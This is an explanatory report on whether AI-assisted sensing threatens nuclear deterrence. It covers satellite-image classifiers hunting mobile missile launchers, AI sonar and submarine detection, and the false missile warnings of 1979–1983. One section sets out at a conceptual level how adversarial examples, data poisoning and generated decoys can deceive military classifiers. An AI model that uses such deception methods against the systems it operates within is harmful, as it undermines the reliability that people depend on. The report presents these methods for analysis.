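| Either look is enough, errors independent | 99 | about 20,000 | 0.5% |

A neural network tends to repeat its errors when it searches a second image of the same scene, because their causes often persist. If it mistakes a timber lorry for a launcher at noon, it will probably do so again an hour later. It may also miss a launcher under a good camouflage net both times. As in missile warning, an independent check requires a different kind of sensor, and preferably a different model.

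None of the four rules would give an attacker much confidence in a first strike. Requiring both looks to agree leaves 19 launchers free to retaliate. Accepting either look leaves only one launcher, but puts 20,000 lorries on the target list, far more than the number of warheads any country has.

Knowing where to look reduces the number of false alarms. If the attacker watches only the roads around known garrisons, and those roads carry 100,000 vehicles, the same detector raises about ten false alarms in one look. AI search is therefore most dangerous to a force whose location other intelligence has already narrowed down. This gives the owner another reason to disperse the force early in a crisis.

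### When the pictures change

The calculation above assumes that the error rates are known, but they may hold only for the kind of images on which the developers tested the detector. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a test that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described in 2021. An experimental program had learned to recognise a single surface-to-surface missile viewed at an oblique angle. When the testers gave it data from another sensor, which was searching for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right about 25% of the time.

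The program reported 90% confidence in its answers but was right only 25% of the time. Simpson found the false confidence more worrying than the low accuracy and blamed the training data the Air Force had supplied. This was one test of an experimental program, so the 25% should not be taken as typical of military AI. But false confidence undermines the method of ranking candidates by score. The Missouri researchers kept only squares that scored at least 99%, which makes sense as long as a high score means the network is probably right. If the network's wrong answers also score high, they go to the top of the list.

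Developers usually improve image recognition by collecting more pictures for training. This works for driverless cars because pedestrians are easy to photograph from every angle, but Chinese and Russian missiles are harder to photograph. Developers can generate artificial training images instead, though these depend on what the developers already know about the weapon.

The same caution applies to radar. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested recognition software on MSTAR, a set of detailed airborne radar images showing 15 kinds of target, such as tanks and armoured personnel carriers. Marcum and colleagues cite a program that identified 96% of the targets correctly. Telling known vehicles apart in a prepared set of images is much easier than finding one in a province full of lorries. A vehicle's radar image also changes a good deal with the angle of view, so the problem in the Air Force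 test could easily arise with radar too.

Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI system for analysing imagery and other intelligence, has had similar trouble. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Image recognition has improved since then, so Maven probably does better now in clear conditions. But finding nuclear launchers depends more on whether it also does much better in snow and with weapons it has rarely seen.

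By 2026 the United States was using the Maven Smart System in the war on Iran. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. On 28 February, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. Critics blamed targeting errors on excessive reliance on AI.

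The reporting on Minab points to old records more than to a classifier misidentifying a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes an ageing target database whose automated replacement is years late. The Noema essay *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* attributes the strike to data from before the school opened a decade ago beside a Revolutionary Guard facility. People approved the strike, but nobody checked recent satellite images, so a better image classifier would have helped only if someone had run it on a new image.

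These systems still fail when stored information no longer matches what is on the ground, which may take years for a building but only minutes for a launcher's position. The Iran campaign shows that the American military can now process targets very quickly. It provides much less evidence about hidden launchers, since many of the targets on the White House list were command posts and industrial sites.

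### Deceiving the classifier

Nobody tried to fool the program in the Air Force test, but in a nuclear crisis the owner of the launchers would try to. The classifier would be one of the searching side's systems that the owner could attack.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning system misclassifies it. Training in effect draws a boundary between pictures the system classifies as launchers and those it does not. A small change, sometimes one a person would hardly notice, can move a picture near the boundary to the other side. On a real vehicle, the change might be a paint pattern or a few panels. It would have to keep working as the light, angle and sensor changed, which is much harder than altering a digital file.

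The owner could use this to disguise a launcher as an ordinary lorry or make ordinary lorries look like launchers. Creating false targets may be easier, because each one need not be perfect. In the example above, 1,000 lorries that were reliably mistaken for launchers in both looks would cancel most of the benefit of looking twice.

Defense One (2025) reports that Chinese troops practise what they call counter-AI warfare. They change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, feed junk or poisoned data to the opponent's software, and swamp its computers with noise. They also practise noticing when their own machines are wrong. This training doesn't prove that the tricks work against American systems, but it means the United States cannot assume that Chinese vehicles will appear in its sensor data as they did in peacetime.

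Data poisoning corrupts the examples from which a model learns. An attacker might add false pictures to the training set or change the labels on real ones to give the model a blind spot. This is easier when targets are rare. The Missouri team took its sites from a public compilation and had only 94 Chinese examples to train on, so five false entries would have made up about 5% of the set. The researchers checked every picture by eye, twice, which is a sensible defence for a few thousand pictures but impractical for many millions.

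A state can also shape its enemy's training data without breaking into the enemy's systems. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, expect states to limit the genuine examples an enemy can collect, partly by adding fake features to their own real signals. A model trained on those signals would learn the fake features as part of what a real unit looks like. Software that detects fakes would also work less well, because it needs genuine examples for comparison.

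AI can also produce the false signals. Geist and Blumenthal describe generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fakes and a second tries to spot them, and competing improves both. The method became known for photographs of people who do not exist, but engineers could adapt it to imitate how a missile unit appears to a sensor. They could also use decoys, false radio traffic and carefully arranged real equipment to create data that neither software nor people can interpret, so that whoever was searching would know something was there but not what it was.

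*Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reports that generative AI is already being used to imitate messages and voices and to create "ghost" signals. Simpler electronic deception is also spreading. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* recommends transmitters that mimic real targets, and Small Wars Journal (2025) reports an American effort to field decoys that raise the background noise around friendly forces. These methods are for conventional armies, but a nuclear missile unit that uses radios could adopt them.

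Some of these attacks could make a crisis worse. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* warns that a military might flood social media with false signals or disrupt a commercial satellite company to mislead an opponent's AI. The opponent could take the sudden loss of its satellite images as preparation for an attack, even if the military only wanted to hide its forces.

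### Geist's case for the hider

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that AI will not make nuclear forces transparent and may help those hiding them more than those searching for them. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a largely admiring review of the book, Lin (2025) distinguishes two arguments for why more sensors will not solve the searcher's problem.

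The first is about the quality of the data, some of which will be wrong because of faulty sensors or enemy deception. Whoever is searching needs a theory of which data to ignore. Collecting more data cannot provide that theory, because the new data may be wrong too.

The second comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Each new sensor rules out some possible explanations, but the computer also has to fit that sensor's reports together with all the others. If ten similar lorries appear in three successive images, there are about 13 trillion ways to match them up. No known method is guaranteed to solve every large problem of this kind quickly, and a result that takes a week comes too late to find a launcher that moves every hour.

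Lin points out that this result concerns the worst cases, which a commander may never meet. Computers can also find approximate answers with far less work. These objections are sound for most military purposes but weaker for a nuclear first strike, because the hider will try to create hard cases and an approximate answer that leaves ten launchers unaccounted for is not good enough. Geist and Blumenthal add that approximation methods rest on assumptions a deceiver can exploit. Even so, complexity theory cannot establish that 100 launchers are too many to track. It describes how fast the difficulty grows, and tracking that many might still be within reach of a large computer.

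A more practical argument is that the hider knows its own forces, so it can build a simulated attacker, test decoys and routines against it, and keep what works. The seeker has to learn from partial and possibly falsified data. Geist calls an automated system that plans such deception a "fog of war machine". Lin notes that bomber crews responded to radar by jamming it and flying low, and that missile designers responded to missile defences with decoys and multiple warheads. The owners of mobile launchers will probably take countermeasures too.

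But the hider must partly guess how to simulate an attacker, because the seeker keeps its sensors and models secret. Deception also takes money and effort, and Geist and Blumenthal acknowledge that it is worse than useless if the enemy sees through it.

Others expect the seeker to win. The June 2026 AI Frontiers article *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could change the prospects for a disarming strike by the mid-2030s. The danger it describes is one country getting well ahead in AI. Geist's argument works best when the hider's AI is about as good as the seeker's, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. The views would conflict over the United States and China if those countries had similar models, but on either view a small nuclear state facing a much more advanced opponent has reason to worry.

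Recent wars give Geist some support. New America's *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready* lists several surprise attacks in 2025, including Israel's on Iran, that succeeded despite widespread satellites, drones and AI. In these cases, however, the attackers were the ones hiding. AI that improves deception may conceal preparations for a strike on a launcher as well as the launcher itself.

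Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks there is too little evidence to settle the matter. He doubts that better surveillance alone would make a first strike attractive, since the attacker would still have to track and hit the whole force at once. He also observes that people tend to overrate a new technology at first and may underrate it later. Early on, a government could therefore believe its software had found nearly every launcher when it had found only half.

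On the present evidence, Geist seems right about large, well-equipped states. AI has made fixed sites much easier to find and narrows the search for mobile ones, but it still makes too many errors for an attacker who must not miss. Even so, Geist and Blumenthal expect a "more jittery world", in which states cannot measure the balance between attack and defence because each suspects the other of faking what it sees. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Luisa Rodriguez interviewed in November 2025, also think that AI could encourage arms races and riskier nuclear postures even if deterrence holds. For instance, a state that cannot tell whether its decoys are working may build more launchers.

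## Listening for ballistic missile submarines

Ballistic missile submarines have much of an ocean to hide in, whereas mobile launchers have to stay near roads. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that American submarines can stay within range of Russia while patrolling an area of almost 300 million km², about 30 times the area of China. The satellites that threaten launchers are little help in finding submarines, because neither radar nor daylight penetrates far into seawater. A nuclear reactor also lets a submarine stay submerged for months. According to *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026), a submarine that an enemy has located is usually fairly defenceless, so captains put avoiding detection first.

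All modern navies hunt submarines to protect their ships, and driving a submarine away may be enough for that. Disarming a nuclear opponent is much harder because, as with mobile launchers, the attacker has to find, follow and destroy the whole force at once. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, argues that the submarines' owner can add uncertainty at each of these stages, and that the attacker is unlikely to keep track of a whole fleet over a long crisis.

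### Sonar

Searchers rely mainly on sound, because low-frequency sound can travel hundreds of kilometres through water. Passive sonar only listens, using an array of hydrophones, or underwater microphones, to pick up the noise of a submarine's pumps, turbines and propellers. Small differences in when the sound reaches each hydrophone show its direction. To work out the distance, the listener has to move or compare bearings with a second array. Navies fix these arrays to hulls, tow them behind ships and lay them on the seabed. Aircraft drop sonobuoys, which are floating hydrophones with a radio.

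Submarine designers respond by isolating the machinery from the hull and making propellers quieter. Stefanick thinks quieting is advancing faster than detection, since passive detection ranges appear to be shrinking despite better sonar and software. Quiet submarines occasionally even collide, as the British *Vanguard* and the French *Le Triomphant*, both built to carry nuclear missiles, did in the Atlantic in February 2009.

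Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo. Sound travels through seawater at about 1.5 km per second, so an echo after 20 seconds means an object 15 km away. It can detect a submarine that makes no noise, and Stefanick notes that navies have come to depend on it more as submarines have become quieter. But the pulse loses strength on the way out and back, so a submarine can usually hear the searcher well before the searcher hears the echo. Sound-absorbing coatings weaken the echo further.

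Sound also bends in the sea. Its speed depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity, and its path curves towards water where it travels more slowly. This leaves shadow zones that little sound from a given source reaches, where a submarine may be able to hide. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), a study of how warming affects underwater sound, finds that detection ranges are shrinking in most of the areas it covers.

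### Magnetic fields and surface waves

A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and navies have used magnetometers to look for this distortion since the Second World War. They also demagnetise their own submarines, which according to Fetter and Sankaran probably removes 95–99% of the disturbance. What remains weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive can detect a submarine only ten times further away.

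Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an ordinary magnetometer can detect a well-demagnetised submarine a few hundred metres away. A superconducting quantum sensor, which can measure fields 50 billion times weaker than the Earth's, might extend this to a few kilometres. *Quantum Technology for Military Applications* (2021) gives a possible range of 6 km and points out that sonar reaches further. These ranges are optimistic for the open sea, where natural fluctuations in the Earth's field are far stronger than the submarine's signal.

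Even if a sensor worked perfectly out to 3 km, it would cover a circle of about 28 km² (π × 3²), so a patrol area of 1 million km² would need about 35,000 sensors. The circles must overlap to avoid leaving gaps, which raises the number to about 43,000. The thousandfold gain in sensitivity is valuable, because the same area would need 100 times as many sensors with a range of 300 metres. But covering the 300 million km² open to American submarines would take more than ten million of even the better sensors.

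Fewer sensors are needed if they move. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that 10,000 airborne drones or 100,000 underwater ones, each with a detection range of 5 km, could scan the whole American patrol area once a day. That is roughly as many airborne drones as there are commercial aircraft in flight at any moment, or as many underwater drones as there are ships at sea. By the same arithmetic, scanning 1 million km² would take about 35 airborne drones, which a rich country could afford. However, a submarine moving at 10 km/h could be anywhere within 240 km by the next day's pass, and the drones might have to fly over waters that the submarine's owner defends.

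Radar satellites offer an indirect way to detect submarines. A moving submarine pushes water aside, which raises a very low hump and wake at the surface, and it can set off waves along the boundary between warm and cold layers below. Either may alter the small ripples that reflect radar. These changes are fainter when the submarine is deeper or slower, and wind, currents and ships also alter the ripples. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, found that neither space-based nor quantum sensors meaningfully improve detection.

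More exotic detection methods are also limited by range. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a quantum gravity sensor would have a range of hundreds of metres at best. A submarine's reactor also emits antineutrinos, which no shielding can stop, but they pass through nearly all detectors too.

### What AI adds to sonar

Sanchez found that one technology, AI applied to passive sonar, does help find submarines. A hydrophone records shrimp, rain, whales and merchant ships along with any submarine. A neural network can learn to pick out the faint, steady tones of rotating machinery, which a tired operator might miss. It can also monitor many recordings at once.

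A calculation shows why Sanchez calls the improvement evolutionary. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of distance. Software that could recognise a sound half as intense would detect the submarine about 41% further away and cover twice the area. A submarine that radiated half as much sound would cancel the gain. Stefanick argues that the software cannot be made ever more sensitive, because a setting that detects fainter submarines also produces more false alarms. Rare targets cause the same difficulty in satellite images.

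Limited training data is another constraint. Sonar software learns best from recordings of the submarines it is supposed to find, but the quietest ones are the hardest to record. A navy may have plenty of recordings of its own submarines but very few of an opponent's running slowly on patrol.

AI can also combine reports from different sensors. A sound too weak to justify sending an aircraft may be worth investigating if a nearby magnetometer registered something at the same time. After a contact, software can estimate where the submarine might have gone and direct drones to the most likely places. Strachan (2026), in *From CONOPS to Kill Chains*, imagines such a network. Gliders measure the water so that computers can predict how sound will travel, while a large underwater drone tows a hydrophone array above listening devices on the seabed. When these sensors detect a submarine, the drone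 releases a smaller one, which rises to the surface and radios a short report to an aircraft.

The small messenger drone is necessary because radio barely works underwater. Sound can carry messages, but it takes more than a minute to travel 100 km, carries little data and may alert the submarine. AI can process recordings on board so that only a summary has to be sent, but it cannot make the summary arrive quickly.

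Energy is just as limiting. Strachan describes a fuel-cell drone, Guardian, with a range of 5,000 km and an endurance of 45 days. If it covered that full distance over 45 days, it would average 4.6 km/h. A submarine travelling at 10 km/h would move beyond a 3 km detection radius in little more than half an hour. The drone can go faster, but doubling its speed takes roughly eight times the propulsion power, which cuts its range to about a quarter.

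Some gliders draw energy from temperature differences in the sea and can operate for very long periods, but *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) finds them too slow and weak to keep up with a submarine. Battery-powered drones would have to take over from one another as their batteries ran down, and the number needed to make submarines detectable across even part of an ocean would probably be enormous. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that only a nuclear-powered drone could match a missile submarine's speed and endurance.

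### The trial at RIMPAC 2026

The US Navy tested AI sonar in July 2026 at RIMPAC, a multinational exercise near Hawaii. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) reports that MH-60R helicopters dropped sonobuoys, and SensorMAX, a system made by the arms company Lockheed Martin, analysed the sound and helped crews identify targets.

Lockheed's sonar classifier has a new feature: operators can retrain it during a mission. When they identify a new sound, they label it, update the classifier and send the new version to the helicopters over an encrypted link. This is useful because a submarine's recorded sound varies with ocean conditions and the sensor, as Military Aerospace's *Lockheed demonstrates AI-enabled sonar classifier updates during RIMPAC* explains.

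All the performance claims come from the maker, Lockheed Martin (2026). It says each round of retraining takes less than five minutes and a crew can manage eight sonobuoys at once, twice as many as before. It also says the exercise "proves" that helicopters with AI can detect and track underwater threats faster and more effectively than traditional methods. The company's announcement does not give the detection range, false-positive rate or type of submarine.

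In *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*, Fabey quotes Lockheed Martin engineer Richard Whitfield, who said that SensorMAX cut the initial detection phase by seven and a half minutes, rather than the expected five, in an experiment before RIMPAC with a standard training target. Whitfield did not say how long the phase normally takes, so the saving could be most of it or a small part. About RIMPAC, he said only that initial identification went better than expected. He considers the system ready for real operations, but Navy officials are not discussing their immediate plans for such technology.

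Even if every claim is accurate, the trial has little bearing on the search for missile submarines. A helicopter listens to a small patch of sea around its buoys, which is useful for defending ships or pinning down a submarine that something else has already found, but not much help when the submarine could be anywhere in the Atlantic. Rapid retraining may also create a new vulnerability. A submarine or decoy that played misleading sounds could lead operators to mislabel them, and the update would then spread the mistake to the other helicopters within minutes.

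### Will the oceans become transparent?

Electronics engineer David Stupples, cited in Asia Times, thinks that AI and connected sensors could make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s, much as radar did for the skies. This view depends more on the number of sensors than on any one of them. The think tank CSIS argues similarly in *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection* that submarines could cross most of the sea undetected because sensors stayed in one place, but that mobile drones with active sonar and better data processing are taking away that advantage.

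Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a five-layer sensor network that China is trying to build across the western Pacific, from the seabed to space. In an exercise in August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces shared tracks and data on sea conditions in real time. Some Chinese articles claim that an AI system could reduce an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, cited by Asia Times, point out that achieving this would require several layers of connected sensors and probably a great deal of data on how the target sounds.

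Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), a September report by Bruce Jones and David Victor, reaches the opposite conclusion. It accepts that the AI revolution is real but finds that physics, for now, keeps the seas far from transparent. According to the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026), Jones and Victor argue that underwater physics sharply limits "kill webs", networks that connect sensors to weapons, so stealth will matter more than connectivity. In O'Connor's *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (2026), Jones explains that physics limits the range, speed and volume of communication with an underwater drone. Just crossing the Atlantic or Pacific uses up much of the drone's space, energy and computing power.

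Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, told O'Connor that growing fleets of drones would make the seabed more transparent over time. Her prediction is compatible with the Brookings finding if the change happens mainly in coastal waters and straits. In testimony to a US commission on China, Horowitz (2026) also expected Chinese underwater drones to be a growing challenge, especially in narrower areas such as the Taiwan Strait.

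The sceptics have the better case for the open ocean. The comparison with radar is misleading because radio waves travel through air about 200,000 times faster than sound travels through water, and they bend much less. Sanchez and Stefanick both expect missile submarines to remain survivable for decades, although Stefanick is affiliated with the same Brookings centre as Jones, so their views may not be fully independent. The Brookings report sensibly qualifies its conclusion with "for now". Forecasts covering decades deserve less confidence than those about submarines now at sea, because batteries and sensors will change even though the way sound travels will not, and AI may speed up the research that improves them.

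### Following a submarine out of port

An attacker can avoid searching the ocean for a missile submarine by trailing it from port. Stefanick assumes that satellites can detect any submarine in port or on the surface nearby. An attack submarine, built to hunt ships and other submarines, can wait outside the harbour and follow the missile submarine when it leaves. It then only has to maintain contact, and a short-range sensor may be enough for that.

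Sensors could also detect submarines as they pass through straits. The Hudson Institute's *Sustaining the Undersea Advantage* proposes concentrating uncrewed sensors at such choke points and in the opponent's home waters. Covering a strait 250 km wide, roughly the width of the Luzon Strait between Taiwan and the Philippines, would take a row of only about 42 sensors with a 3 km radius, instead of tens of thousands. But the row detects a submarine only as it crosses. A day later, at 10 km/h, the submarine could be anywhere in about 180,000 km² of open water. The attacker soon has to search again unless something follows the submarine continuously.

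A country can make its missile submarines harder to follow by sending its own attack submarines and aircraft to check the route, or by releasing decoys. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys could accompany each missile submarine. Trailing also occupies expensive vessels. According to Stefanick, the United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 but only 50 in 2022, and it would need them for many other tasks in a war.

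Geography makes this a bigger problem for Russia and China than for the United States. American submarines reach the deep ocean easily and patrol alone. Russian and Chinese submarines are based close to American allies and are easier for American submarines to detect. Both countries therefore keep missile submarines in bastions, areas near home that they protect with aircraft, ships, mines and shore-based air defences. Russia probably uses the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, and China the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea.

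A bastion is much smaller than an ocean, which helps the searcher, but its owner can also fill it with sensors. Stefanick argues that new technology will probably protect missile submarines more than it threatens them, since a country can install and maintain equipment far more easily near its own coast than near an enemy's. The argument is persuasive for at least the next few years, because drones too slow to chase a submarine across the Pacific can still guard a stretch of the South China Sea.

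Bastions can also cause inadvertent escalation. In a conventional war, American submarines might enter one to sink Chinese attack submarines, and China could mistake this for an attempt to destroy its nuclear missiles. The political scientist David Logan, whom Stefanick cites, suggests that the United States may have to limit its hunt for Chinese submarines to reduce this risk, even if it loses some conventional advantage.

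### Large fleets and single patrols

The United States has 14 ballistic missile submarines and keeps several at sea. Britain and France each have four and generally keep at least one on patrol while the others are in port, training or under repair. The number on patrol greatly affects an attacker's chance of following them all. The table shows this chance, assuming that each submarine is equally likely to be followed, independently of the others.

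| Chance of following each submarine | One on patrol | Two on patrol | Five on patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 59% |

These percentages are invented, and the table again makes the generous assumption that each submarine's chance of being trailed is independent of the others'. If every submarine in a class has the same noisy pump, or an enemy has broken the code used for their orders, a larger fleet gives less protection than the table suggests. Still, a modest improvement in trailing matters far more to Britain or France than to the United States. Britain and France each have one main base for their missile submarines, so an enemy knows where to wait, although they also know which waters to guard.

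A second submarine can put to sea in a crisis if one is ready, but satellites may detect it leaving, and the enemy may take its departure as preparation for war. France also has nuclear missiles on aircraft, but Britain's own nuclear weapons are all on submarines. If Britain lost the submarine on patrol, it would have to rely on those in port, whose locations are known. Submarines on patrol keep radio silence, so the government might not learn of the loss for some time. With no other missiles at sea, it would then have to decide whether an accident or an enemy was responsible.

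## The false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Officers in the American and Soviet warning systems have had to decide how to interpret screens showing missiles that did not exist. In November 1979, data from a simulated attack entered live American computers. In June 1980, a faulty chip added missiles to American warning messages, and in September 1983, Soviet software classified sunlight as missile launches.

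Minor false indications were common. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, lists 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. In these calls, duty officers at the main command posts compare their data. Infrared satellites prompted many of the calls because other sources of heat and light can resemble a missile's engine, and a less sensitive detector might miss a real launch. Over the same 18 months, officers held another 147 missile display conferences, about two a week, to assess possible threats to North America.

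Only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders. One came from a radar that picked up a falling rocket body, and another from a Soviet submarine exercise in which one missile's path seemed to point towards the United States. The other two were the false attacks of November 1979 and 3 June 1980. No alarm had ever led to a missile attack conference, the highest level, which includes the president.

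### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD in Colorado showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls this a distortion.

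*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded a report on the incident from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. SAC and the Pentagon received some satellite and radar data directly, without going through NORAD's computers, and within 60 seconds their officers noticed that it did not fit an attack.

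Brown wrote that officers judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment, so the two figures may be measured from different starting points. By the end of the alert, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

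Accounts also differ on how far the nuclear forces reacted. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown's account is probably more accurate because he had the records and was writing to the president within two weeks of the incident, although he had reason to play it down.

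Brown also assured Carter that the incident could not recur, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. But in March 1980, during a test at a new radar site, software matched a simulated target to a real one. NORAD convened a conference one minute after the simulation began, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980). This did not count as a valid warning because the site was not yet in service. Moving testing off the live system was a more reliable remedy. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, puts the cost of the separate test centre at $16 million.

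### A string of stray twos

The 1980 alarms came from test messages that NORAD continuously sent to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May 1980 a chip in the device that assembled them began randomly replacing some zeros with twos. A message that should have reported 000 missiles might report 002 or 200.

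The fault first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and an alternate command centre's showed 9,000. Nobody put forces on alert, but NORAD began to investigate. The fault returned on 3 June and lasted much longer. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, pieced together that night from several conflicting official accounts. The times below are Washington time.

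| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 02:27 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:29 | SAC's display has cleared; crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
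| 02:39 | The Pentagon convenes a missile display conference |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The Pentagon raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 02:58 | SAC ends its alert |

Officers had three reasons to disbelieve their screens, according to Hart and Goldwater. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles, all listed as already landed. NORAD's own screens never showed any missiles, because their data travelled by another route, as the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) explains. But NORAD had no display of what it was sending to everyone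 else.

The defence secretary wrote in a later memo to Carter (Brown 1980, *False Missile Alerts*) that the right people had recognised the false indication within two to three minutes. It still took 33 minutes to end the alert. Hart and Goldwater say the threat assessment conference was held to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous, since NORAD had already called the data false nine minutes earlier. His scepticism seems justified, because raising the level of the conference set off further precautions, including the take-off in the Pacific.

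The alarm may also have reached the White House. Robert Gates, a later CIA director, recounted that a call at three in the morning woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200, and a third cancelled the alarm a minute before Brzezinski planned to ring the president. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979 and Kimball to 3 June 1980. June fits better, because that alarm began at about 02:25 in Washington and the displays showed 200 and then 2,020 missiles. If so, the duty officers had probably already dismissed the attack by the time Brzezinski was preparing to wake Carter.

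NORAD then put its computers back into the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false warning recurred. Engineers had installed software to catch the error, but it did not work. SAC again sent crews to start their engines within about two minutes. NORAD formally rejected the warning after three and a half minutes, but SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes had passed.

Investigators blamed a chip worth 46 cents. They may not have found the whole cause. Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests, and Podvig points out that stray twos cannot explain a display of 9,000 missiles, or a display of six on 6 June. NORAD changed the format of its test messages, added checks that each outgoing message matched the original data, and installed a screen showing what it sent. These changes would have helped whatever the cause, but GAO's *Tactical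 Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony from 1985, reports that false events were still occurring.

### Sunlight on high clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from a new satellite system. The Soviet Union had added the satellites that year to extend its warning time from about 15 minutes with ground radars to perhaps 30. The system reported one launch from the United States, then four more.

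Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out what the satellite on duty would have seen. It watched American missile fields at a very shallow angle, along the edge of the Earth, so that the atmosphere would absorb most stray sunlight. But at that moment the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were in line. High clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight straight into the infrared sensor, above much of the air that would normally absorb it. As different clouds caught the light, the computer would have counted more launches. Forden and colleagues call the cloud explanation a guess, but the alignment supports it. So does the Soviet Union's apparent decision the next year to watch the same fields from a second orbit, since the sun could not dazzle both satellites at once.

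Petrov recalled in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that a group of operators told him they had registered no missiles, but protocol required him to base his decision on the computer's output. The alert had passed 28 or 29 automatic checks, and its strength and clarity made him suspicious. He rang army headquarters and reported a malfunction while any missiles would still have been in flight. He was sure only after 23 minutes, when nothing had landed. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar, which would have detected incoming missiles some minutes after the satellites, showed nothing unusual.

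Petrov also reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. This was a judgement about strategy that no sensor could have supplied. The same reasoning would not have helped in 1979 or 1980, when the displays showed hundreds or thousands of missiles. It could also have been wrong, because an attack on the command system might begin with only a few missiles.

Popular accounts, which often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, probably overstate his role. At least three higher levels of command would have assessed the alarm, and the Soviet Union had organised its forces to retaliate after absorbing an attack, so a launch would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Petrov could not have known how his superiors would react, though. Much of what the public knows about that night comes from his own recollections, whereas the American incidents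 left a much fuller written record.

### Why two kinds of sensor

In 1979 and 1980 the sensors worked correctly, but the computers that relayed their data produced false warnings. In 1983 the sensor itself responded to a misleading signal. A second source of information helped in all three cases, but a second source is less useful if it can fail for the same reason as the first.

American warning rules require both heat and radar evidence because the two kinds of sensor make different errors. Sunlight on clouds can look like a missile's heat to a satellite, but it does not create a radar track. In October 1960, an American warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which an infrared detector looking for rocket engines would not have registered. A second satellite of the same design gives weaker confirmation than a radar does, although the second Soviet orbit shows that a different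 viewing angle can remove one cause of error.

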